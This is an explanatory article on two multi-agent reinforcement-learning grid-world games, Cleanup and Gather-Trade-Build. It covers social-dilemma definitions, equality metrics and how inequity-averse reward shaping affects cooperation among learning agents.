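# Cleanup and Gather-Trade-Build: two grid-world games for studying cooperation and taxation among learning agents

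## What the two games are and the ideas they rest on

Cleanup and Gather-Trade-Build are grid-world games, which are small simulated worlds divided into squares where several computer programs move around and collect rewards. Researchers use them to study how groups of learning programs behave when each program has its own score. The programs start by acting more or less at random and learn their strategies by trial and error over many rounds. The behaviour the group settles into is the result of the experiment.

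Hughes, Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced Cleanup in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018). Five players share an orchard and a river. They earn points only by picking apples, at one point each. Waste builds up in the river, and apples stop growing when there is too much of it, so somebody has to leave the orchard and clean. The cleaner misses out on apples while everyone gets the benefit. The game is based on an old puzzle in social science. Classical models of self-interested choice imply that people will fail at this sort of task, yet people do maintain irrigation systems and share fisheries. The behavioural models that could explain this covered only games with one simple choice, and Hughes and colleagues wanted a setting that included space, time and learning.

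Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, built the other game at the research arm of the software company Salesforce. They called it "Gather-and-Build" in that preprint and Gather-Trade-Build in the journal version, also titled *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022). Agents gather wood and stone, trade them for coins, and earn more coins by building houses. More skilled builders earn more coins for the same house, so incomes diverge. A separate program, the planner, sets an income tax and shares out the revenue equally. They built the game because governments can hardly experiment with tax rates on real populations, and economists who work out optimal taxes on paper have to simplify heavily, for instance by assuming how strongly people's earnings respond to a tax. In a simulation, researchers can try millions of tax schedules and let the agents adapt to each.

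The problem in Cleanup is the under-provision of a shared good, a clean river. If nobody cleans it, nobody earns anything, so getting it cleaned can leave every agent better off. The problem in Gather-Trade-Build is a conflict between equality and the incentive to work. A tax moves coins from rich agents to poor ones, but it also reduces the gain from building another house, and the most skilled agent may well end up worse off. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) discusses social dilemmas and taxation together because in both a planner may be able to choose rules under which self-interested behaviour benefits the group.

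### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent is a program that observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action, usually by giving each available action a probability. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) separates the policy from the learning algorithm, the procedure that changes the policy from experience. Play is divided into episodes. An episode of Gather-Trade-Build lasts 1,000 steps, after which the world resets but the agents keep what they have learned.

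Reinforcement learning is the trial-and-error method that both teams used. The agent's objective is its total reward over time, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. A discount factor $\gamma$ fixes how much less: at $\gamma = 0.99$, a point that arrives 100 steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a point today. In both games a neural network holds the policy, so changing the behaviour means changing the network's adjustable numbers, its weights $\theta$. One standard recipe, the policy gradient, adjusts them in the direction

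$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Q(s,a)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\right]$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the discounted reward the agent can expect after taking that action. The second factor is the change in the weights that would make the action more likely, and the first scales that change. The algorithm usually compares $Q$ with the average expected reward in the same situation, so actions that did better than average become more likely and those that did worse become less likely.

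The agent repeats what went well rather than planning ahead. When a reward comes long after the action that caused it, the connection is hard to learn. This is true of cleaning a river, because the apples appear later, somewhere else, and often in front of another agent.

With several agents in one world, the usual mathematical description is a Markov game, also known as a stochastic game, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It consists of

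- a set of possible states of the world;
- a set of actions for each agent;
- a transition function, giving the probability of each next state once all the agents have acted;
- a reward function for each agent, which also depends on what all of them did.

"Markov" means that the current state contains everything from the past that is relevant to what happens next. In the versions used here, the agents see only part of that state. A Cleanup agent, for example, sees a window of 15 by 15 squares.

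Cleanup and Gather-Trade-Build are mixed-motive games, in which each agent has its own reward and there is room for both cooperation and conflict. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes mixed-motive games from those in which the agents share a single reward and those in which their gains and losses cancel out.

Cleanup would become a team game if every agent received the group's total reward. Hughes and colleagues decided against this, mainly because they wanted to explain how cooperation arises among individuals with separate interests, and a shared reward removes those separate interests. A shared reward can also reinforce unhelpful actions. In an example from Maisonhaute and colleagues, one of two agents walks away from a resource just as the other collects one. The team's reward goes up, so the first agent learns to walk away.

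### Learning while the others learn

When an agent learns alone in a fixed world, an action that worked well in the past will, on average, work well again. The agent can't rely on this when other agents are also learning. In the Rock-Paper-Scissors example that Maisonhaute and colleagues use, agent A at first always plays Rock, so agent B does best to learn Paper. Then A adapts, and Paper stops being a good answer even though the rules are the same. To B, the world appears to have changed. This is called non-stationarity, and some authors describe it as a moving target.

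Both games have this property in a strong form. What an agent gains by cleaning the river depends on how many others are cleaning, and that number changes throughout training. In Gather-Trade-Build the planner also learns, so the reward for building a house changes with the tax rates while the agents are still learning whether to build. Zheng and colleagues describe this two-level setup as highly unstable, and they needed special training schedules to make it work.

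### From one choice to many steps

The simplest model of a social dilemma is the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher persuaded two colleagues in early 1950 to play a game with this structure a hundred times in a row, and Albert Tucker came up with the story about prison sentences to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists.

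Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. In one common set of payoffs, both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator 0. Each player therefore gets one point more by defecting, whatever the other does. But if both defect for this reason, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Players have two reasons to defect here, greed and fear. Greed is a reason because defecting against a cooperator yields 4, while cooperating with them yields only 3. Fear is a reason because a player whose partner defects gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A game can be a dilemma with only one of these reasons. In Stag Hunt, each player does best when both cooperate, so the only reason to defect is fear that the partner will defect. In Chicken, the only reason is greed.

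In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) objected that real dilemmas rarely involve just a single choice. Cooperation takes time and comes in degrees, people can partly see what others are doing while they decide, and they have to learn both what to decide and how to carry it out. The paper therefore applies the term "cooperative" to whole policies rather than to individual moves. It defines a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game in which the payoffs to cooperative and defecting policies over many steps have the same ordering as in the classic dilemmas.

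Leibo and colleagues tried this on two games of their own. In Gathering, two agents collect apples, and each can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from play. In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey and earn more if both are nearby when it is caught. The researchers trained agents under different conditions, which produced more and less cooperative policies. For Gathering, they classed the policies trained with plentiful apples, which rarely used the beam, as cooperative, and the aggressive policies trained with scarce apples as defecting. They then had pairs of policies play each other and entered the average scores in a two-by-two table.

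Both games produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, but giving the agents a larger neural network led to more defection in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues suggest this is because defecting is the harder skill in Gathering, where the agent has to hit a moving rival, while hunting together is the harder skill in Wolfpack. They compared only two network sizes, which is thin evidence for a general rule about larger networks but enough to make their point that a payoff table leaves out how hard each strategy is to learn.

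Their definition covered two players. Hughes and colleagues extended it to larger groups by comparing what a cooperator and a defector earn for each possible number of other cooperators. Cleanup is one of the games they built to fit the extended definition.

### Public goods and commons

Dilemmas with many participants come in two broad types. In a public-goods dilemma, a person makes a personal sacrifice to provide something that everyone shares, and is tempted to leave that sacrifice to others. In a commons dilemma, the shared thing already exists, and a person gains privately by using it up.

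Cleanup is a public-goods dilemma, a type of game still used as a test. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) puts current language models into a descendant of Cleanup. The standard example of a commons dilemma is Harvest, in which apples regrow faster when more are left nearby and never regrow in a patch that agents have stripped bare. Each agent gains by picking quickly, but the group does better if its members hold back.

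*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) contrasts the asymmetric provision in Cleanup with the symmetric restraint in Harvest. In Harvest, every agent faces the same temptation and has to resist it in the same way. In Cleanup, some agents have to clean the river while others eat, so a group can keep the river clean and still be very unequal unless its members take turns. Gather-Trade-Build belongs to neither type, because the coins from a house go to the agent that built it.

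### Measuring how a group is doing

Total reward is the obvious measure for a single learner, and it normally rises with training, but in a group it can fall. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, trained agents on a forerunner of Harvest. One agent alone learned to harvest sustainably. A group did nearly as well as it ever would at the very start, when its members moved at random. By around episode 900 they had become so good at finding apples that they began to strip the map, and at the low point they collected less than half of what they had collected by moving at random. Total reward recovered from about episode 1,500 because agents learned to knock each other out of the game with a "time-out" beam, which left fewer of them harvesting at any moment but also made the group less peaceful. Perolat and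 colleagues concluded that no single number can describe such a group, and proposed several measures. Two of these, total reward and equality, recur throughout the work on Cleanup.

Collective return is the reward of all agents in an episode taken together. (The formula in Hughes and colleagues' supplement also divides by the number of steps, which changes the scale but not the ranking of groups that play for equally long.) Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, the economist's usual measure of inequality. For $N$ agents with rewards $R^1, \dots, R^N$,

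$$\text{equality} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R^i - R^j|}{2N \sum_i R^i}$$

The numerator sums the differences in reward between all pairs of agents, counting each pair twice, and the denominator scales this sum by the group's size and total reward.

If three agents in a group of five earn 100 each and the other two earn 10 each, the collective return is 320. The six pairs of one rich and one poor agent each have a gap of 90, and the other pairs have none. Counted twice, the gaps add up to 1,080. The denominator is 2 × 5 × 320 = 3,200, so the Gini coefficient is 0.3375 and equality is 0.66.

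Zheng and colleagues use a slightly different formula, which multiplies the Gini coefficient by $N/(N-1)$ before subtracting it from one, because the ordinary coefficient never reaches 1 in a small group. If one agent out of five has everything, the Gini coefficient is 0.8, and the uncorrected equality is 0.2 instead of the expected zero. With the correction, the group in the earlier example scores 0.58. Equality figures from the two games are therefore not directly comparable, and they also measure different things, apples in one game and coins in the other. Neither formula is defined for a group with no reward at all, which is where a Cleanup group ends up if nobody cleans.

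Productivity, in Gather-Trade-Build, is the total number of coins that the agents earn. Taxation changes it only if the agents work more or less in response, because all the revenue goes back to them. One of the planner's possible objectives is equality multiplied by productivity. If the rewards in the example were coins, that product would be 0.578 × 320, or 185. Splitting the coins evenly would raise it to 320 if everyone went on working as before. Because the objective multiplies the two quantities, the even split would still score higher after a large loss of output, up to 42%. The measure also leaves out effort, so two agents with equal coins count as equal even if one of them worked far harder. Zheng and colleagues therefore also consider a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, where coins raise an agent's utility and labour lowers it.

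## Cleanup: the rules and why self-interested learners fail

An episode of Cleanup begins with a dirty river, an empty orchard and five agents in the middle of the map. In the original version by Hughes and colleagues, an agent can move, turn or fire a beam on each step. It picks an apple by walking onto it, and apples are the only source of points. The game resets after 1,000 steps.

Agents can fire two beams. The cleaning beam removes waste from the river and earns the agent nothing. When the fining beam hits an agent, the target loses 50 points and the agent that fired loses 1, but there is no penalty for a miss. Hughes and colleagues included fines because costly punishment is so important in human dilemmas. However, a self-interested learner has little reason to fine others. It loses a point, the group loses 51 in total, and if the target then starts cleaning, the other agents benefit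 as much as the one that fired. In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) trained agents on an open-source copy of the game and found that the agents rarely punished each other.

On each step, new waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 until waste covers 40% of the river. No apples grow at this saturation point, and every episode starts just past it.

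### What the numbers imply

The 2018 paper doesn't specify how much waste appears at a time. According to *Clean Up*, the documentation for a port of a version that DeepMind released later, at most one clean square turns dirty per step, with probability 0.5. Over 1,000 steps, that adds about 500 squares of waste, give or take about 16 by chance, and the group has to clear the same number to keep the amount of waste in the river steady.

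Split evenly, this is 100 squares per agent, or one every ten steps. A lone cleaner would have to clear a square every other step for the whole episode. In an open-source copy of the game, one well-aimed shot can clear up to three squares, so a skilled cleaner has some time to spare. Not every agent needs to clean. In the most successful groups that Radke and colleagues trained, two of the six members did most of the cleaning and the other four did most of the picking.

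Two passages in the 2018 paper conflict about how fast apples grow. According to the main text, growth falls linearly as waste builds up. The supplement gives the probability of a new apple as $0.125x$, where $x$ is the "saturation" of the river. If saturation means the share of the river covered by waste, apples would grow faster in a dirtier river, which is the opposite of how the game works.

The settings in later code show that the main text is right. *Clean Up* lists a maximum growth rate of 0.05, reached only when the river is completely clean, and a threshold of 0.4 at which growth stops. The equation that connects these settings appears in Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, a later study from the same laboratory. Let $w$ be the number of polluted river squares divided by the number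 of all river squares, which is also how *SocialJax* (2025), a newer implementation, measures pollution. Below the threshold, the probability that an apple appears on an empty orchard square in one step is

$$p(w) = 0.05 \times \frac{0.4 - w}{0.4} = 0.125\,(0.4 - w)$$

So the 0.125 in the supplement is the correct number, provided that $x$ is the distance below the threshold rather than the amount of waste. This is almost certainly what the supplement meant. (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues trained their own agents with a maximum of 0.03 and a threshold of 0.32, so the exact numbers vary between experiments, but the straight line is the same.)

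When the river is clean, each empty square has a 5% chance of growing an apple on each step. At 20% waste the chance is 2.5%. At 39% waste, just below the level where growth stops, it is 0.125%, or on average one apple per empty square every 800 steps.

The formula also gives a rough value for clearing one square. Suppose the river has 100 squares and the orchard has 100 empty ones, which are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, not taken from the real map. Clearing one square of waste lowers $w$ by 0.01 and adds 0.125 apples per step across the orchard, or one extra apple every eight steps, for as long as the river stays one square cleaner than it would have been. If the five agents pick equally, the cleaner gets one of these extra apples every 40 steps.

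Over a few hundred steps, that could easily make up for the time spent on one shot. But this is true only while the agents can pick everything that grows. Once there are more apples than they can reach, clearing another square adds nothing to anyone's score, and the agent at the river loses time it could have spent picking. Whether cleaning is worthwhile for an agent therefore depends on how much the others are already cleaning.

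### When a game counts as a social dilemma

The 2018 paper's formal definition of a sequential social dilemma is based on this dependence and splits policies into two sets, cooperating and defecting. As in the earlier definition by Leibo and colleagues, the labels apply to whole policies, so an agent that divides its time between the river and the orchard can still be a cooperator.

Write $C(k)$ for the average payoff to an agent that cooperates when $k$ of the other agents cooperate, and $D(k)$ for the payoff to an agent that defects under the same circumstances. In a group of $N$ agents, $k$ runs from 0 to $N-1$. The game is a sequential social dilemma if all of the following hold:

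1. $C(N-1) > D(0)$. Agents do better when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects.
2. $C(N-1) > C(0)$. A cooperator does better when everyone else cooperates than when everyone else defects.
3. Defecting pays the individual in at least one of two situations. Either $D(k) > C(k)$ when $k$ is small, which is the fear condition, or $D(k) > C(k)$ when $k$ is large, which is the greed condition.

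(Hughes and colleagues use slightly different notation. They count all the cooperators in the group, including the agent itself, which leaves one of their terms undefined: the average payoff to cooperators in a group that has none. Counting only the other cooperators fixes this, and Hughes, Zhu and colleagues read the definition the same way.)

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the case $N = 2$. With the payoffs used earlier, $C(1) = 3$, $D(0) = 1$, $C(0) = 0$ and $D(1) = 4$, so the game meets the first two conditions and has both fear and greed.

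A sequential social dilemma is also *intertemporal* if defecting is the best choice in the short term. More exactly, for any starting state and any policies of the other agents, the policy that earns the most over a short enough period must be a defecting one. In Cleanup, an agent that cared only about the next ten steps would pick the apples around it, because most of the apples that cleaning produces would grow later. This condition separates Cleanup from the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where the whole payoff arrives at once.

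### Reading a Schelling diagram

A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, plots $C(k)$ and $D(k)$ as two curves, with the number of other cooperators on the horizontal axis. At each point on that axis, the higher curve shows which choice is better for the individual. Greed appears at the right-hand edge and fear at the left. The difference between the right-hand end of the cooperation curve, where everyone cooperates, and the left-hand end of the defection curve, where everyone defects, shows how much is at stake for the group.

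The diagram also shows where self-interested agents might settle. The number of cooperators tends to fall where the defection curve is higher, because a cooperator gains by switching, and to rise where the cooperation curve is higher. A state in which no agent can gain by changing its own choice is a Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the defection curve is higher everywhere, so the only equilibrium is mutual defection. In Chicken, the curves cross, and in equilibrium one player cooperates while the other defects.

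In games like these, the payoffs are part of the rules. They aren't in Cleanup, because nobody can write down in advance, move by move, what a good cleaning or free-riding policy looks like. Hughes and colleagues therefore trained both kinds of policy. They created free-riders by removing some agents' ability to clean, and encouraged the other agents to cooperate by adding a small group reward to their individual rewards. They repeated this with different mixtures of the two to get the points on the curves.

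The resulting diagram satisfied both conditions on mutual cooperation. It also satisfied the greed condition, since the fifth agent did better by free-riding when the other four cleaned. According to the description of the diagram that comes with *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*, an open-source copy of the game listed on the index site Ecosyste.ms, an agent can "almost always" gain by defecting.

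Hughes, Zhu and colleagues re-examined the 2018 diagram and listed it as meeting the greed condition but not the fear condition. The fear condition requires a lone cooperator to end up worse off than agents in a group of defectors. Under Cleanup's rules, however, everyone gets zero if nobody cleans, and a lone cleaner can get less than zero only if another agent fines it.

Hughes, Zhu and colleagues also made a diagram from records of 120 people playing Cleanup in groups of five. A player counted as a cooperator if they spent at least 76 of an episode's 2,000 steps cleaning. The average numbers of apples at the two ends of the diagram were as follows.

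| | No other cooperators | Four other cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 150.0 | 372.2 |
| Player defects | 109.6 | 465.5 |

The results clearly show greed but not fear. A lone free-rider among cleaners collected 93 more apples than a player in a fully cooperative group, but a lone cooperator also collected about 40 more than players in groups where everybody defected. (Those groups still got some apples because, in the human version, each episode started with a clean river and a full orchard.) The curves must therefore cross somewhere in between. This makes Cleanup, at least as these people played it, look more like a five-player Chicken than a five-player Prisoner's Dilemma, because each player would rather somebody else cleaned but is better off cleaning if nobody else does.

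A second check on the same records gave a similar result. Players who cleaned more than their group's average collected fewer apples than the others in the group, but groups that cleaned more collected more apples overall. This pattern is typical of the public-goods games economists run in the laboratory.

### What the diagram does and does not establish

The procedure used on the learning agents has one clear advantage over the human records, because the researchers decided which agents would free-ride. The people who cleaned chose to do so, and groups with five cooperators may also have contained better players, in which case skill explains part of the gap between 109.6 and 372.2.

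Even so, the word "prove", which Hughes and colleagues use of their diagrams, is a little strong. Their definition applies to a game together with two chosen sets of policies, and they chose the sets by training. A more efficient cleaner, or a group that took turns at the river, might earn more and change the distance between the curves. The cooperators also learned from a different reward, so the two kinds of agent differed in more than behaviour. The diagram does establish that Cleanup has cooperating and defecting policies with the payoffs of a social dilemma. That is enough to rule out the possibility that the game is merely a coordination exercise in which everyone's interests align.

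The diagram can't show what an agent free to choose whether to clean would learn, because the free-riders in the experiment had no way to clean and the cooperators had extra encouragement to do so. It compares the payoffs of two finished policies and leaves out the process of finding them, which is a large part of the difficulty.

### Two ways to fail

Hughes and colleagues trained self-interested learners as a baseline, using A3C, a standard policy-gradient method in which 24 copies of each agent gather experience in parallel. The groups failed to reach a good outcome. Radke and colleagues got the same result with six agents and a different algorithm, after 160 million training steps in each of eight runs. In a typical run, one agent did the cleaning, the other five depended on its work, and few apples grew. These similar failures suggest that the problem isn't specific to one algorithm.

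Self-interested learners fail partly because they have an incentive to free-ride. Once the others do enough cleaning, an agent that understands the game perfectly and wants only its own apples will stay in the orchard. More training would not help, since a better learner would, if anything, free-ride more reliably.

The other part is credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier action led to a reward. Suppose an untrained agent wanders to the river and fires the cleaning beam. The river starts with waste above the threshold, so the first shots produce no apples, and just below the threshold apples are still very rare. When one does grow, it is in the orchard, possibly out of sight, because the agent sees only seven squares in each direction on a map that Hughes, Zhu and colleagues give as 23 by 16. The agent then has to walk over and pick the apple before anyone else does.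 If it stops cleaning in the meantime, new waste, which arrives about every other step, undoes its work.

Picking an apple earns an agent 1 point immediately, so the evidence that picking helps is quick and consistent. The evidence for cleaning is slow to arrive and mixed up with the effects of what four other agents were doing. An agent that has never cleaned also finds more apples when another agent cleans, so whatever it was doing at the time appears to have caused the improvement. Fines probably make learning harder early on, since one accidental hit from an agent acting at random cancels out the points from 50 apples.

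The incentive problem and the credit-assignment problem can in principle occur separately. An agent playing alone would get every apple that grew, so it would have no incentive problem, but it would still have to discover that shooting at the river makes apples appear later somewhere else. If five agents understood the game perfectly, they would have no credit-assignment problem, but each would still prefer the others to clean.

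In a training run it's harder to tell whether bad incentives or a failure to learn is to blame, but the Schelling diagram helps. If a lone cleaner does better than an agent in a group that never cleans, then a group with no cleaners is not in equilibrium, because any member would gain by starting to clean. A group stuck with no cleaners has therefore failed to learn something in its members' own interest, and bad incentives alone don't explain that. Incentives are a more natural explanation for groups like the ones Radke and colleagues describe, where one agent cleans and the rest see no reason to join in.

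Rewarding cleaners or punishing free-riders changes the incentive, but an agent still has to connect the reward with the cleaning. A reward that arrives at the moment of cleaning can solve this credit-assignment problem, though something has to supply that reward. Hughes and colleagues proposed using agents that dislike unequal rewards, which is meant to address both the incentive problem and the credit-assignment problem.

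### Why not reward everyone for the group's total?

The simplest way to remove the incentive problem is to give every agent the same reward, based on what the whole group collects. Free-riding then no longer benefits an agent, because it gains as much from an apple picked by another agent as from one it picks itself. Hughes and colleagues reject this approach in principle and also call it ineffective in practice.

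Their practical objection is the "lazy agent" problem. With a shared reward, an agent that does nothing is still rewarded whenever its teammates do well, so it gets little signal to change its behavior. As the group grows, it also becomes harder to tell whose actions led to each reward. In Radke and colleagues' setup, each of six agents received the average of all six rewards. An agent therefore got a sixth of a point for each apple it picked, and the same for each apple the other five picked while it was doing something unrelated. Sharing the reward also did not shorten the delay between cleaning and apples.

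Shared rewards work better in Cleanup than this suggests. In the experiments of Radke and colleagues, groups with a fully shared reward did far better than self-interested ones, but they were wasteful. Usually four of the six agents cleaned and only two picked apples, and in two of the eight runs the split was three and three. *Clean Up* describes this as the opposite of free-riding, because too many agents clean the river while ripe apples go unpicked. "Ineffective" is therefore too strong, since a shared reward does get the river clean, but the agents are bad at dividing the work.

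The objection in principle, that a shared reward assumes away the agents' separate interests, is stronger. A shared reward is also unavailable in many realistic situations. A designer may not be allowed to see everyone's rewards, for privacy reasons, for instance, and agents with different owners have no common total to maximise. Agents trained on a group reward also adapt closely to their training partners, which Hughes and colleagues regard as a form of overfitting.

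Radke and colleagues found that a group doesn't need fully shared interests to do well. They divided the six agents into two teams of three, or three teams of two, and had them share rewards only within their team. Under both arrangements, the agents earned more than when all six shared rewards, and they tended towards the efficient split of two cleaners and four pickers. There was still free-riding, since with three teams this split meant that one whole team did no cleaning and relied on the other two teams to do it.

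## Agents that dislike unequal rewards

Hughes and colleagues left each agent with its own apples and added a penalty for inequality to its training reward. They took the penalty from a model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. The model fits behaviour that pure self-interest can't explain. In the dictator game, for example, one person decides how much of a sum to hand to a stranger, and most people give between 10% and 50% when a selfish player would give nothing. In a group of $N$ players with payoffs $r_1, \dots, r_N$, player $i$ has the utility

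$$U_i = r_i - \alpha_i B_i - \beta_i A_i$$

Here $B_i$ measures how far the player is behind the others, and $A_i$ how far it is ahead:

$$B_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j:\, r_j > r_i}(r_j - r_i), \qquad A_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j:\, r_j < r_i}(r_i - r_j)$$

The first sum runs over everyone who has more than player $i$, and $\alpha_i$ sets the penalty for being behind. The second runs over everyone who has less, and $\beta_i$ sets the penalty for being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt argued that most people mind being behind more than being ahead, so $\alpha > \beta$. Hughes and colleagues loosely call the two terms envy and guilt, though the method doesn't require the agent to feel anything. In a learning agent the terms are intrinsic rewards, which the program subtracts from the agent's reward before training the agent on the result.

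### Comparing rewards that arrive at different times

The formula assumes that all players get their payoffs at once. In Cleanup, one agent may pick an apple on this step and its neighbour three steps later. Applied step by step, the formula would penalise the first agent for a lead that is about to disappear. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare fading totals of past rewards, called traces:

$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

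On every step, the program shrinks agent $j$'s old trace slightly and adds its new reward. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\lambda$ is a setting that makes the past fade faster. The agent then trains on its reward minus the same two penalties, with traces in place of payoffs in both sums:

$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \alpha_i B_i^t - \beta_i A_i^t$$

The 2018 paper has a wrong subscript in the penalty for being ahead, and *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives the correct formula. Each agent observes everyone's trace on every step, which the game itself doesn't provide.

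The 2018 paper gives no value for $\lambda$, but in a follow-up from the same laboratory, *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) multiply the old trace by 0.975 on each step. An apple therefore counts for half as much after about 27 steps.

Suppose the game has only two agents, a harvester that picks one apple every ten steps and a cleaner that picks none. The harvester's trace settles at around 0.1 / (1 − 0.975) = 4, and the cleaner's stays at 0. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$. With these values, the harvester loses 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 points per step, or 2 points for every point it earns, and the cleaner loses 5 × 4 = 20 points per step.

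If the same two agents are in a group of five and the other three pick as fast as the harvester, the harvester is ahead of only one of the other four. Its penalty falls to half a point per apple, so picking is still worthwhile. If a second agent switches to cleaning, the penalty rises to a full point per apple (or about 0.7 of a point if later penalties are discounted at 0.99 per step), and the harvester gains little or nothing by picking.

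### Guilt works in Cleanup and envy in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues tested the two terms separately. In Cleanup, groups of five agents with the penalty for being ahead reached a much higher collective return than self-interested learners. Two of the five consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group didn't need fines to keep them cleaning. The penalty for being behind brought no improvement.

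By contrast, in Harvest, the commons game, the penalty for being ahead helped only a little, even when all five agents had it. The penalty for being behind helped much more, even when only one agent had it. That agent fined the others for picking too much, and the group's harvest became sustainable, but the fines cancelled out a large part of what the group collected.

The example's numbers show why an envious agent would fine so freely. With each hit, it loses 1 point and takes 50 off the target's trace. If the target keeps picking at the same rate, its trace takes about 100 steps to overtake the envious agent's again. So by giving up 1 point, the envious agent avoids losing 20 points per step for about 100 steps.

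When Hughes and colleagues delayed the intrinsic reward in a further experiment, the benefit disappeared, both for guilt in Cleanup and for envy in Harvest. This is good evidence that the penalties help agents learn, as well as changing which behavior earns the most reward. A late penalty still reduces the total reward from free-riding over an episode, but it no longer arrives close to the action that caused it. Hughes and colleagues call inequity aversion an "early warning system" because a lead over the others shows up at once, long before free-riding hurts the agent's own harvest.

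### Why the two games differ

According to Hughes and colleagues, guilt gives agents a clear signal to clean in Cleanup, because an agent that is ahead can shrink its lead by cleaning, which makes apples grow for the others. Envy gives no such signal, since fining a free-rider doesn't make cleaning any more attractive. In Harvest, cooperating means leaving apples alone. Guilt is a noisy signal there, because whether an agent is ahead depends on the constantly changing arrangement of apples. A fine, by contrast, penalizes an agent while it is over-picking.

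They support this with a short calculation. Say that over a short period a defector earns $d$ and a cooperator earns $c$, with $d > c$, and that a fraction $x$ of a large group cooperates. The group's average is then $d - (d-c)x$, which puts a defector $(d-c)x$ above the average. If guilt penalises this lead with weight $w$, the defector ends up with

$$d - w(d-c)x$$

This is less than $c$ once $x > 1/w$, so guilt can sustain cooperation only if enough agents are already cooperating. In the earlier example, one apple adds 40 to the harvester's trace over time, so $\beta = 0.05$ gives a $w$ of about 2 and a threshold of about half the group. Hughes and colleagues argue that the first behaviour agents learn produces several cooperators in Cleanup but not in Harvest. The explanation depends on this premise, which the experiment with delayed rewards doesn't test.

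A recent replication supports the main result for Cleanup but not all of the explanation. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained five agents with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, and let them see the whole map. These are averages over eight runs:

| Agents in Cleanup | Collective return | Return of the poorest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 248 | 5 |
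| Inequity-averse, as in 2018 | 964 | 96 |
| Inequity-averse, with look-ahead and estimated rewards | 1,353 | 252 |
| Altruistic | 1,530 | 0 |

Inequity aversion almost quadrupled the return, with a different algorithm from the one used in 2018. But the signal was less clear than Hughes and colleagues thought, because an agent can also get rid of its lead by not eating. When the penalty for being ahead was strong, agents stopped eating, and the groups harvested nothing in any of the tuning runs. Mohamed and colleagues attribute this to the traces, which record only past rewards. An agent that has just eaten therefore appears far ahead of one that is cleaning, even if apples are about to grow for the cleaner.

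Their remedy, in the third row, adds a look-ahead, which estimates what each agent is about to earn. Each of the five agents then took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. These agents also estimated each other's rewards instead of being told them, so the look-ahead may not account for all of the rise from 964 to 1,353. But when the agents saw only a window of 15 by 15 squares, as in the original game, the look-ahead gave wrong estimates of who was ahead, and cooperation collapsed.

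In the Harvest replication, groups of seven inequity-averse agents averaged a total reward of −1,935, compared with 211 for self-interested ones. Only fines can push the total below zero. The 95% interval extends about 4,600 points either side of the average, so the average is a poor guide to a typical run. Still, the result suggests that the policing Hughes and colleagues saw is fragile. When several agents can each reduce the inequality they dislike by fining whoever is ahead, they may end up fining each other.

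Wang and colleagues tested the account differently, by letting an evolutionary algorithm choose the social preference. Each agent's intrinsic reward came from a tiny neural network that took everyone's traces as input, and the algorithm kept and varied the networks that did well. In Harvest, the successful networks had two large weights of opposite sign. In Cleanup, one of the two weights shrank to almost zero, which they interpret as a simpler preference, for other agents to be rewarded. This fits the idea that the two games need different preferences. It also suggests that guilt helps in Cleanup because it makes an agent care about the others' apples, and that equality itself may matter less.

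### The limits of built-in guilt

Hughes and colleagues admit that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable". A selfish agent is not penalized for being ahead, so it can stay in the orchard while guilty agents clean for it. In Cleanup, the group therefore did well only when guilty agents made up a large part of the population. Hughes and colleagues list two other weaknesses. The agents react to past outcomes instead of predictions, which is a known problem in games with a lot of chance, and somebody has to choose the mix of preferences in the population.

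Agents don't all need the same preference, though, and variety may even help, provided that the average agent cares a great deal about the others. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) gave each agent a target angle for dividing rewards between itself and others, from 0° for selfish to 90° for fully altruistic. In Cleanup, mixed populations with an average angle of 75° earned the highest collective returns, ahead of uniformly altruistic ones, while mixed populations averaging 15° earned about zero.

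A deeper objection is that the preference is built in. A dislike of inequality only partly explains how cooperation arises among self-interested agents, because the dislike itself needs an explanation. Wang and colleagues looked for an evolutionary one. When each agent had its own evolving reward network and met random partners, the networks evolved to be selfish, and the agents in Cleanup did no better than agents with no social preference, which earned about zero.

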